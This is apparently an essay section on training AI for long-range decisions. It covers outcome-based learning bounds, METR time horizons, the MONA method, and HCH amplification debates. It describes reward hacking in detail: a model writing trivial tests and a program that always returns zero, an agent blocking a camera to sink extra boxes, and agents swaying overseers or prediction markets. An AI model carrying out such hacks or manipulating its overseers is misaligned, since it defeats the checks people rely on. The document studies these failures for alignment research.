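The same paper's main theorem concerns how much data each kind of feedback requires. The usual expectation was that final results teach far less, because a single score at the end does not show which step went wrong. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each with H steps and only a total score. A program looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals. The developer then trains on these estimated rewards as if someone had rated each step. When the developer uses the rule to predict how well any new policy (way of choosing actions) will do, the error is at most about

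H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

up to a constant factor. Here |R| is the number of candidate rules, one of which must be correct, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy does. To calculate it, take each combination of situation and action, divide how often the new policy produces it by how often the recorded attempts did, and keep the largest ratio.

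For a fixed error, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts. This growth is polynomial, not exponential as many had feared. Learning from true step rewards also depends on C, so learning from final results is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. A rule could overrate one step, underrate the next and still match the total, so the proof has to account for errors that cancel. Such errors can be detected by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation but differ before or after it.

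Much depends on C. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first option. The ratio is 2 at each step but 2²⁰, about a million, for the whole sequence, because the recorded agent would almost never have made all 20 choices that way. The theorem needs only the single-step ratio when a situation contains no record of how the agent reached it. But when a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the situation includes all the text so far. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the step ratio is then essentially the ratio for the whole sequence.

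The equivalence also has exceptions when an agent gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps whose reward depends on d features. The number of attempts an agent needs grows roughly with d² if it receives a reward after each step, but exponentially in d if it receives only the final total.

For coding and mathematics, the theorem weakens the case for paying people to mark every step. It has little effect on Ought's argument, because the theorem assumes that the totals are available. In the coastal case, n is the number of comparable fifty-year plans that have run their course, which is close to zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. And if no recorded city has faced the sea levels expected in 2075, the coverage term C is infinite for any policy that has to deal with them.

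### Day-long tasks and distant consequences

Training for long tasks in 2026 relies heavily on checkable results. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have more trouble using it for work like deciding what to research next, where success has no clear definition or takes a long time to show. For the same reason, progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*.

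The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long skilled people take over each task and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a threshold, usually 50 percent. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November 2026 update on public models, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America relays the claim that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

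These results count against any claim that long work requires a person to approve each step, since an agent that finishes a day-long task has carried a plan through many dependent stages. But the horizon measures how much work a task takes, which has little to do with how long its consequences take to appear. For example, a council can approve a sea wall in ten minutes, but it may take decades to learn whether the decision was right.

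Suppose a model's horizon is 24 hours and continues to double every four months. Fifty years of full-time work is about 100,000 hours, or roughly twelve more doublings, so the horizon would reach that length in about four years. A model could then do a whole career's worth of work on a coastal plan, but the plan's main effects would still be about fifty years away, and nobody could use them to train the next model until then.

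Skill at checkable tasks might still transfer to long-range judgment. A model that has learned to trace dependencies through a large program may also be better at tracing how a wall changes where people build. The evidence so far is mixed. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

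OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern, though for research work rather than forecasts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 46 percent on tasks of that length in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still had trouble with research judgment and with planning experiments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. METR had acknowledged much of this about its original tasks, writing in a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgments.

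Developers can test transfer to another one-day task by checking the result the next day. With a fifty-year forecast, they would have to rely on it before they could check the result, so someone still has to judge whether the model's reasoning about year 50 is good enough to act on.

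## Training on one step while approving for the long run

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an agent on one step at a time, while an overseer rates each step for how useful it will be later. It bears directly on premise 1, the claim that short-sighted training yields systems that do not weigh the long run. Farquhar and colleagues stated the method as a training objective, proved which incentives it removes, and tested it on three small tasks.

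### The objective

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i and aᵢ for the agent's action. In this notation, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E is the average over everything that could happen on the way. One-step training keeps only the first term, r(sᵢ, aᵢ). MONA does the same but builds that reward from two parts:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

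The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action led to.

In the sea wall example, the early effects are the immediate reward, and the overseer's forecast of the late effects is the approval. If the overseer foresees only a share of the late effects, that share acts like the weight on year 50, and the agent learns to recommend moving only if that share is above 0.32.

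In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training. In ordinary training, the algorithm learns by trial and error which early actions lead to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. Under MONA, an early action gets credit for a later reward only if the overseer expected that reward.

In the incentive theorem, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could earn more by setting that thing directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this is true when arrows lead from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, arrows lead from the present action through every later situation to every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can therefore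 still gain by influencing the approval, for example by persuading a planner that the wall will hold longer than it will.

Two further theorems describe how well such an agent can perform. If approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would collect on average, one-step training finds the best policy. If approval equals the later reward that some expert would collect on average, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, a planner who always builds walls out of habit might still know how the city would fare if someone else moved the district first and the planner then took over. Acting alone, the planner scores −200. An agent trained on the planner's approval moves the district and scores +140, because it takes whichever action leaves the planner in the best position.

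Both theorems assume that the approval is correct. Nobody can supply the correct figure for year 50, so the theorems show only that a one-step rule is no obstacle in principle. How well the agent does in practice depends on the overseer's forecasts.

### Writing tests, then passing them

One experiment imitates people relying on an AI system to help measure its own work. Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, short programming problems described in words. In the first step the model wrote ten tests, each stating what a correct program should return for some input. In the second step it wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A separate copy of the model graded the tests, with instructions to check that each was valid and correct but no mention of whether they covered the whole problem.

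That makes a two-step hack possible. If the task is to count something in a list, the model can write tests that all use an empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Every test is correct, and the program passes them all.

The researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds and gave both methods the same rewards. The only difference was whether credit for the second step passed back to the first. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on more thorough tests that were not used in training. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better. The MONA models also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to prefer them.

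On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, why the model did not write trivial tests. A trivial test is as correct as a thorough one, so a grader that checks only correctness should not score it lower. Lindner thought the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the setup as realistic, because a human judge who understood the task imperfectly would also find ten nearly identical tests a bit strange.

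So the protection may depend partly on the overseer at least mildly disliking the first step of a hack. This seems a fair assumption for many hacks, because preparing one usually means doing something odd. The protection helps less with near-term bias. The first step of the sea wall plan is to protect streets where people already live, which doesn't look strange.

The model sometimes cheated within a single step instead, by writing a program with a special case for each of its own tests. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

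### Blocking the camera

In the test-writing task, "later" means the model's next reply. To study longer plans, the researchers used a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each episode lasts at most 50 moves. Each box that falls in adds one point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one falling in. But an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can then push two into the hole.

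The researchers computed a well-behaved policy, which sinks one box and stops. The overseer's approval of a move depended on that policy's expected performance afterwards. Blocking the camera does not help the policy sink its one box, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

The researchers then varied the optimization horizon. With accurate approval, the agent trained on one move at a time sank one box. As the horizon grew, the agent learned to block the camera from more starting positions. It switched to this strategy once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the extra point.

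Next they added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, an agent with a one-move horizon often failed to sink any box and needed a longer horizon to succeed. The errors hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began, so fewer horizons gave competent and honest behavior. Some still worked, and Lindner recalled a range of something like five to fifteen moves. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, though it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

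A longer horizon makes up for a poor overseer in this grid because real points arrive within a few moves and outweigh the overseer's mistakes. It doesn't help the city, because if the developers extend the horizon from one step to five years of measured results, they only add five years in which the wall does well.

A medium horizon can even be worse than a short one. Lindner described an example from the paper's appendix in which one path gives rewards of roughly 1, then −10, then 100, while the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only one step takes the first path and ends with 91, while an agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Examples like this prevented the researchers from proving a general rule about how behavior improves or worsens as the horizon grows.

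Random error is also fairly harmless. Filan objected that people's mistakes have a structure, and Lindner agreed that systematic bias could cause more trouble than noise. Lindner still expected that an agent could overcome many such biases by looking a little further ahead, partly by assuming that people correct mistakes once shown them. But a bias toward the near term is systematic, and looking a little further ahead may not reach the effects that the overseer undervalues. Ordinary chatbots may provide evidence on this, because developers already train them on people's ratings of single replies, which Lindner considers close to MONA. Research on those raters' systematic errors should therefore carry over.

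### An overseer that has to learn

The overseer in the grid came from a policy that already encoded the right behavior. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with an overseer that had to learn from examples. Heath started with data the original team had released on agents controlled by a neural network. With ordinary training, these agents blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, they hacked the reward 0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent.

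Heath then trained two simple classifiers on sampled positions and moves. One estimated the probability that play would go as intended, and the other estimated the probability of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath tried horizons of one and four moves, two training set sizes and several ways of calibrating the estimates. No agent trained with learned approval went back to frequent hacking. The best one never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed at the task.

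These were small pilot runs, and most configurations ran only once. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The low hacking rate might mean that MONA works with an imperfect overseer, or only that this overseer was too weak to teach the agent anything. Much longer runs could show which explanation is right.

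### Six ways to produce approval

Heath's classifiers are one answer to where approval should come from, a question the MONA paper leaves open. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possible sources, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A planner who doesn't know how to relocate a district would see no use in buying land inland, even if the agent could manage the relocation well. A less restrictive overseer assumes the agent will continue the task and predicts how useful the step will be, without watching what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be the right choice in many cases, because people can judge a plan more easily than they can make one.

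An overseer can also leave the prediction to a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent's plans then have to make sense to the predictor, who may not share the overseer's aims. Suppose a market pays out based on the flood damage the city records in 2075. If traders notice that a plan will leave the city with a lenient damage survey, they will bet on low recorded damage. The plan then earns high approval, and the overseer may never learn that the lenient survey was the reason.

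The remaining methods carry the task through to the end. In one, the overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator or the real world and bases approval on the score. This blocks any hack that the overseer would be very unlikely to complete, but the agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing one by accident. Reward hacking returned in an experiment on loan decisions when the researchers computed approval from simulated outcomes this way. In another version, the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator. Its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning if the simulator is perfect, while an imperfect simulator at least gives it no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

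In the extreme case, the overseer lets everything actually play out, observes the rewards and passes them back as approval. Then rᴬ is the sum of later rewards, MONA's objective is the same as the ordinary one, and the method has no benefit.

The central dilemma for long-range judgment is how closely approval should follow real results. Someone who worries that the overseer will misjudge what happens in year 50 has good reason to want approval to follow results more closely. But the closer it follows them, the more it restores the incentive that one-step training removed, which is to get a good score by any route, including routes the overseer would reject.

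The dilemma is less severe when the overseer becomes more accurate by understanding more. If a planner learns why people build behind sea walls, the approval improves and no new hack becomes worthwhile. The problem arises when the overseer gets better at predicting the score without understanding what produces it. It also arises only if the score is flawed, since a measure that captured everything people cared about in 2075 would leave nothing to hack.

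A fifty-year plan can't be replayed in full anyway, and the simulator is itself a forecast. If it leaves out the new construction that a wall encourages, it will score the wall too highly, and an agent trained against it can learn to exploit its other mistakes. The city could then have the incentives of outcome-based training without accurate outcomes.

A small amount of real feedback may be safe. A reply in the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues recommends showing the overseer of an agent working on a computer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many silly errors and give the agent little room for a longer scheme. It would not help much with consequences that take decades to appear.

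Another commenter there compared a MONA agent to a standard model in economics, in which each generation serves its own interests and can anticipate what the next will do, but does not care how the next will fare. Such generations can work against each other. On the coast, an overseer might approve buying land inland this year, then approve selling it next year because of a housing shortage. Both steps would get high approval, but the district would never move. Someone from the MONA side replied that they hoped for little conflict of this kind, because the overseer is supposed to support long-term plans, but accepted that a bad enough overseer could cause it. A long plan therefore needs an overseer who is consistent from step to step as well as far-sighted.

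### What Move 37 would have cost

Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA gives up much the same strategies that Byrnes expected audits to exclude, those that work for reasons the overseer can't see. They too use Move 37 as an example, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move looked like a blunder at first, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer would not have predicted its value, so MONA would have had great difficulty teaching it.

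In Go, people can trust a winning move they do not understand, because the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery, or it might exploit a flaw in the score. Farquhar and colleagues think people often can't tell which, and for very capable systems they would accept losing some discoveries to avoid the exploits. They do not recommend MONA for present systems, because developers can usually still detect and fix reward hacking in them.

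Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought about it for a long time and did not treat it as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea, though they were not sure it was the best move. Filan thinks a strong amateur would probably have rated it poorly, but a top professional at the time might have rated it highly. Some of the openings that Go programs have since introduced are better examples. The first move looks bad to a person, and its value becomes clear only after several exchanges in which the obvious replies fail. Even then, looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see its value, in a game of around two hundred moves.

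If Filan is right, the loss depends heavily on how much help the overseer has. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate a surprising move before rating it, and expected that a Go program trained this way could become much better than people even if it missed some brilliant moves. Lindner compared this to research supervision, where an adviser often recognizes that a student's proposal is excellent but could not have thought of it. Filan proposed testing the idea by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed that player.

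Go would be an easy test of long-range judgment, though, because an overseer can check a surprising move by playing it forward ten moves and looking at the board. A planner checking a surprising coastal policy can also follow the argument for ten steps, but each step is another prediction about people and the sea.

### Is approval only an imagined reward?

Richard Ngo argued against this kind of training in 2020, before the MONA paper. To approve an action for the long run, an overseer has to predict its consequences and judge how good they are. In Ngo's view, this amounts to calculating a reward mentally, and the overseer would usually do better to wait and see what happens. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary training, the overseer can give no reward at first and then a high or low one when a reply arrives, whereas a one-step overseer has to judge the email immediately.

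Ngo also showed that the one-step rule does not by itself rule out any behavior. Take any approval function M, which gives a rating to each action a in each situation s. Then define a reward for moving from s to the next situation s′:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is the highest approval of any action a′ in the next situation. Suppose γ is 1, commissioning a seabed survey has an approval of 10, and the best action after that has an approval of 8. The survey then earns a reward of 10 − 8 = 2 now and lets the agent earn 8 more later, for a total of 10. An agent that maximizes total reward will therefore make the same choices as one that maximizes approval at each step, so if long-range planning helps one of them, it also helps the other.

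Manipulation can return in the same way. Filan retells an example from Ngo in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which includes pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined propaganda is persuasive, the overseer rewards the paragraph that leads to it. An overseer who imagined the future in less detail would be safer, but Ngo argued that such an overseer could not train a very capable agent. For example, someone overseeing the construction of a rocket would have to foresee, months ahead, which bolts it would need.

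Rohin Shah, who later became one of MONA's authors, agreed that one-step training need not produce short-sighted thinking and that having to predict consequences is a handicap for the overseer. But nobody can wait a hundred years to grade a single action, so someone has to predict the consequences. Shah preferred to leave that to the overseer, because developers don't yet know how to make sure that an agent's idea of a good consequence matches their own.

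Shah's main defense was that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A slightly wrong reward can encourage an agent to seek power or exploit a loophole without limit. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting points, which a person rating each action would not have approved of. Ngo answered that a small error in how the overseer decides what to approve can distort many ratings at once, and that an attentive overseer could correct a bad reward too.

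Shah also pointed out that the overseer need not be weaker than the agent, since amplification and debate both give the overseer help from AI systems. The agent could then become more capable than any person while remaining less capable than its overseer, who could understand its plans.

By the end, both thought much depended on whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought they can, since people make most of their decisions by habit and rule of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, without working out the consequences.

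Rules of thumb may well protect against hacking. A planner can disapprove of disabling a flood gauge without making any forecast. But the planner has no familiar rule for how a wall will change where people build over fifty years, so approval that takes year 50 into account has to rest on predicted consequences, and Ngo's description fits it well. The drawback Ngo complained of matters less here, however, because Ngo accepted that under any method, agents making plans over years or decades will need feedback based partly on predictions.

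### Seeing the result but not the route

Filan worked out that an imagined reward would do the most harm when the overseer correctly foresees a good-looking result but not the bad way in which the agent will bring it about. For instance, an agent proposes an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer correctly predicts that it will be very profitable but misses the misconduct that the profits will depend on. An overseer who had no idea that a step could lead to a hack would give it no special approval, and one who foresaw the whole hack would disapprove of it.

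Lindner agreed that approval would fail in such a case but thought it uncommon. It requires someone who is very good at predicting the future yet fails to notice that the path to that future is bad, and Lindner found it hard to think of realistic examples. The first step of a hack also tends to look strange or useless, so it will usually earn less approval than an honest step. But Lindner accepted that a prediction market could fail in this way, because some traders may foresee the high score without caring how it comes about.

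Filan then offered a case that is harder to dismiss, in which the agent might set up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and give it a target. The overseer can be fairly confident that the optimizer will meet the target but can't predict how. Forbidding the agent to create optimizers would not be a simple fix, since even asking another person to do something is a mild form of creating one. Lindner said that an overseer who approves of whatever meets the target is again basing approval on the outcome. Designers have to avoid this, Lindner said, but nobody yet has a general method for doing so.

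Long-range plans seem especially exposed to this problem. People usually forecast fifty years ahead from growth rates, past averages and the aims of institutions, which indicate the outcome but not how it will come about. Suppose the agent proposes a coastal authority with a mandate to keep recorded flood losses low until 2075. A planner might reasonably predict that recorded losses will be low, but would find it much harder to predict that the authority will achieve this by redrawing the flood map so that the worst losses no longer count. Lindner's confidence that the dangerous case is rare is more convincing for a one-day task than for a fifty-year one.

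Liang and colleagues (2025) made a related proposal, hindsight simulation, in which people see a simulated outcome of an AI system's action before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues say this is meant to reduce flattery, a form of reward hacking that needs only one step. An answer that pleases a planner today may look much worse once the planner sees a simulation of where the advice leads. The simulation could also counter near-term bias by showing the planner the loss in year 50 along with the wall's early benefits.

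Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, brings back multi-step hacks. For very capable systems, they think it is safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving the overseer AI assistance. But the details of the simulation probably matter. Lindner told Filan that a person who watches a simulated future from outside can be more skeptical than one who has lived through it and been changed by it. A planner who sees the authority redraw its map in the simulation has a chance to object, while one who sees only the recorded losses for 2075 is in the position Filan warned about.

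Premise 1 is therefore wrong as a general claim about short-sighted training. An agent trained on one step at a time can learn to serve the distant future, but only as far as its overseer can foresee it, and no experiment with MONA has yet involved forecasts about the real world over years. Farquhar and colleagues allow one way for the agent's own foresight to affect the rating. The agent can explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, although this also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

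## What is lost when no single person thinks for long

Under MONA the overseer has to supply the foresight, which usually takes time, but HCH gives each person very little. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of processes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think. Time spent waiting for an answer doesn't count toward the limit. Harth thought it unclear whether there is anyone for whom an hour per copy would be enough to produce superhuman answers.

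### Three million years of one-day lives

Another commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a limited version could solve. Each person has one day and can put ten questions to the level below, and the tree has ten levels. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

Together, the minds in this hierarchy do about three million years of work, but each exists for only one day. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask. Someone higher up who works for eight hours and asks all ten allowed questions has 48 minutes for each, including the time to read the answer.

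Christiano guessed that, with the right person, such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", assuming that people could pass each other pointers (short references to material held elsewhere). Christiano added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day would look like at each level, but nobody in the thread described one.

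The total amount of work looks ample, since physics took about 250 years to get from calculus to general relativity, but it is unclear whether people can do that work in one-day pieces. An argument in *Paul's Research Agenda FAQ* shows how easy it is to confuse these two questions. Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a hard result about whole numbers, in 2,000 years, and that a person 20 points lower needs 100 years to match one year of the cleverer person's progress. Someone with an IQ of 120, three such steps down, would then need 2,000 × 100³, or two billion, years. A tree like cousin_it's would pass that total with thirteen levels. But Zhu's figure is for one person who remembers all the previous years of work, and nobody in the tree does.

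Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined agents who start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. As he understood Christiano's plan, the agents were limited to a day because of the cost of training data. He thought a civilization of long-lived people would ease the difficulty, but the plan did not provide one.

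### Time spent catching up

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a skeptic whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The skeptic conceded that they probably could, since each scientist might need a day or two to learn what the earlier ones had found and would have the rest of the week to add to it. But the skeptic did not think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week.

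The length of each life could matter more than the number of lives, as a simple model shows. Suppose each person has t days and needs c days to catch up, which leaves t − c days for new work. If c = 2, people with seven days have five left for new work, but people with one day never reach it, and adding more of them doesn't help. As knowledge accumulates, c also grows, so a tree could make good progress for a while and then stall. Another commenter could easily imagine creative science in which people would spend even a whole week just catching up.

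Christiano answered that nobody has to learn everything. If a theory is that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He claimed that people can distribute any knowledge they can formalize. On this view, intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that people could also reach slowly through formal steps, and a large tree has plenty of people to take those steps.

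That would reduce c, but it risks turning people into what the skeptic called "human transistors", who carry out steps of a computation that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing what they mean. If the room orders dinner, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Similarly, a planner may care a great deal about the coast in year 50, but that concern can't affect a calculation that the planner doesn't know is related to the coast.

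Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning whole, but thought the dispute was largely about how far people can divide intellectual work, which experiments could settle. Christiano hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two but, when asked again two years later, said that they had not appeared and that progress had been much slower than hoped, though still reasonable.

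### Free reading or a few words

Proposals also limit overseers in ways other than node time. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work can easily confuse. Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer is the person with fifteen minutes to a day for each task, who can read whatever fits into that time and mainly has to be trying to help. The low-bandwidth overseer can look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass anything else to other copies without reading it.

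In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses that 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe but 10³⁰ would not, based on how many inputs a team could test for harm. Someone who writes a candidate every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that a deliberate search would find harmful inputs 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. The team's year of work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random inputs, and no comparable effort could cover 10³⁰.

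Developers could record a person's response to every input in the smaller set and replace the person with a lookup table of those responses. Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth overseer can do a task only if many copies of such a table could do it together.

Extra thinking time helps such an overseer very little. A planner shown only the words "sea wall" would learn nothing new about the coast by studying them for a month. People have to do the long thinking beforehand, when they decide how the overseer should respond to each input. Saunders argued that a community of researchers could spend a long time on this. Wei Dai, whose comments prompted much of Saunders's analysis, replied that an overseer following such detailed instructions is doing a computer's job, so developers might as well write the program. Christiano answered that the program might be far too slow to run, and that amplification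 could produce a fast approximation of it.

How much confidence the proposal deserves also depends on which version is meant. The high-bandwidth version is easier to imagine working, because its overseers think much as people ordinarily do. But Saunders warns that Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, so finding the high-bandwidth version plausible is not a reason to share Christiano's optimism about the low-bandwidth one.

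### Skills that need the whole task

Translators have learned from thousands of sentences and usually can't state the rules they follow. They can use this knowledge only when they see a sentence. Wei Dai used this example to argue that splitting a task can destroy knowledge however many people share the pieces, because nobody sees the kind of input that brings it into use. Dai thought the same was true of understanding a request and judging what would help the person who made it. A tree of people who each saw only a fragment would take requests too literally and often miss that a sentence had two meanings.

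In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts the loss and writes, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway," though translations will get worse, and after enough splitting the system may know no French at all and be able to suggest only a dictionary. Christiano hopes the system could recover the ability from outside, by consulting a human translator or by relearning from data what the original person had learned from data. The splitting must preserve a general ability to reason, such that enough copies can become arbitrarily capable. Wei Dai objected that consulting outside experts brings back the original choice between showing them large pieces, which risks corrupting them, and showing them small pieces, which loses what they know.

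Losing unspoken knowledge could hurt near-term predictions more than long-range ones. People tend to acquire such knowledge where they see many examples and get quick corrections. A coastal engineer may have a reliable feel for whether a contractor will finish on time, and splitting the work could lose it. But nobody has seen the results of thousands of fifty-year plans, so the engineer's view of year 50 probably rests more on explicit reasoning, which one copy can write down for another.

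Knowledge of what matters to people is a partial exception, because people can gain it without seeing a forecast come true. Someone who grew up in a low-lying district may need to picture the whole place to grasp what losing it would mean, and a node that receives only a list of property values would miss this. But the node would miss such losses whenever they occurred, including those caused by the disruption of moving the district now, so the omission could push the decision either way.

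### A bureaucracy or a considered judgment

In a discussion of a research plan by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a commenter who mostly defended HCH conceded that "long reflection" is among the tasks it suits least. Long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate danger, would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. The commenter argued that the people in the tree would have to change significantly along the way, and could hardly do so unless each had much more than a day.

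Wentworth was more pessimistic and expected HCH to fail in much the same ways as real bureaucracies. In Wentworth's experience, most people in bureaucracies mean well but lack a clean way to divide a new problem among separate people. Managers also struggle to recognize the best answer in a subject they don't know. They can't solve this by hiring an adviser to choose, because they would first have to recognize a good adviser. Government intelligence services are especially similar to HCH because they exist to inform the person at the top, and Wentworth thought they were no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

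The commenter replied that copies of one person share the same unselfish values, and that HCH could spend more than 99 percent of its time on checking. Rival teams could try different approaches and criticize each other's work. A careful tree might be very inefficient, but if it failed, it would be more likely to admit its limits than to give a confidently wrong answer. Wentworth answered that people watching a tree cannot tell whether it has missed an important question unless they already know the question.

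This reply is particularly worrying for distant effects, because decades may pass before a bad result reveals the missing question. Wentworth acknowledged that a person reasoning alone has the same problem as a tree, and gave this as a reason to prefer simulating a long reflection, which would at least miss only what people would have missed anyway.

The case for HCH starts from a different picture. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question Q, with ordinary tools such as programs, experiments and conversation. An oracle, J, is also available and answers any other question immediately. Write R[J] for the answers the person gives with J's help. If

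J = R[J]

then the person's answers with the oracle's help are the same as the oracle's. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection leaves the answers unchanged. A standard theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be partly random.

Christiano thought that a person with only a few seconds per question could not use the oracle's answers, and the equilibrium would be little better than a first reaction. A four-year-old would do badly even with a few days, because the child would not think to ask how to approach the question. Christiano suspected that there is a threshold of ability and time above which a person can reach good answers to almost anything. If so, what matters most about t, the time per question, is whether it is above the threshold. Fifteen minutes and a day could both be enough for an easy subject, and both could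 be too short for one that takes a month to learn.

### Many short searches

Ajeya Cotra's example of buying a house shows how short pieces of thought can add up to a long one. A buyer is open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighborhoods, and cares about dozens of features such as safety, price and walkability. With enough time, the buyer would look into each neighborhood in turn. Many copies of the buyer can instead divide the work, with one checking a single feature of one neighborhood, another combining the reports on that neighborhood, and others comparing neighborhoods in pairs until one remains.

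Suppose a buyer is choosing among 200 cities with 30 neighborhoods each, and checking 30 features of each neighborhood takes 180,000 checks. At an hour per check, one buyer working 2,000 hours a year would need 90 years, while 180,000 copies working in parallel would need an hour. Comparing the 6,000 neighborhoods in pairs and keeping the better of each takes only 13 more rounds. The search doesn't favor early benefits over late ones. A copy can check the flood risk for 2075 as easily as this year's price, as long as someone included that risk in the list of features.

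Wentworth replied that the example assumes the problem divides neatly, and Cotra agreed that the larger proposal relies on this. Rohin Shah added that it would be enough for a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert, even if the tree doesn't reproduce a long train of thought. This standard is less demanding, but it offers less guidance where nobody has become an expert by seeing long-range advice succeed or fail.

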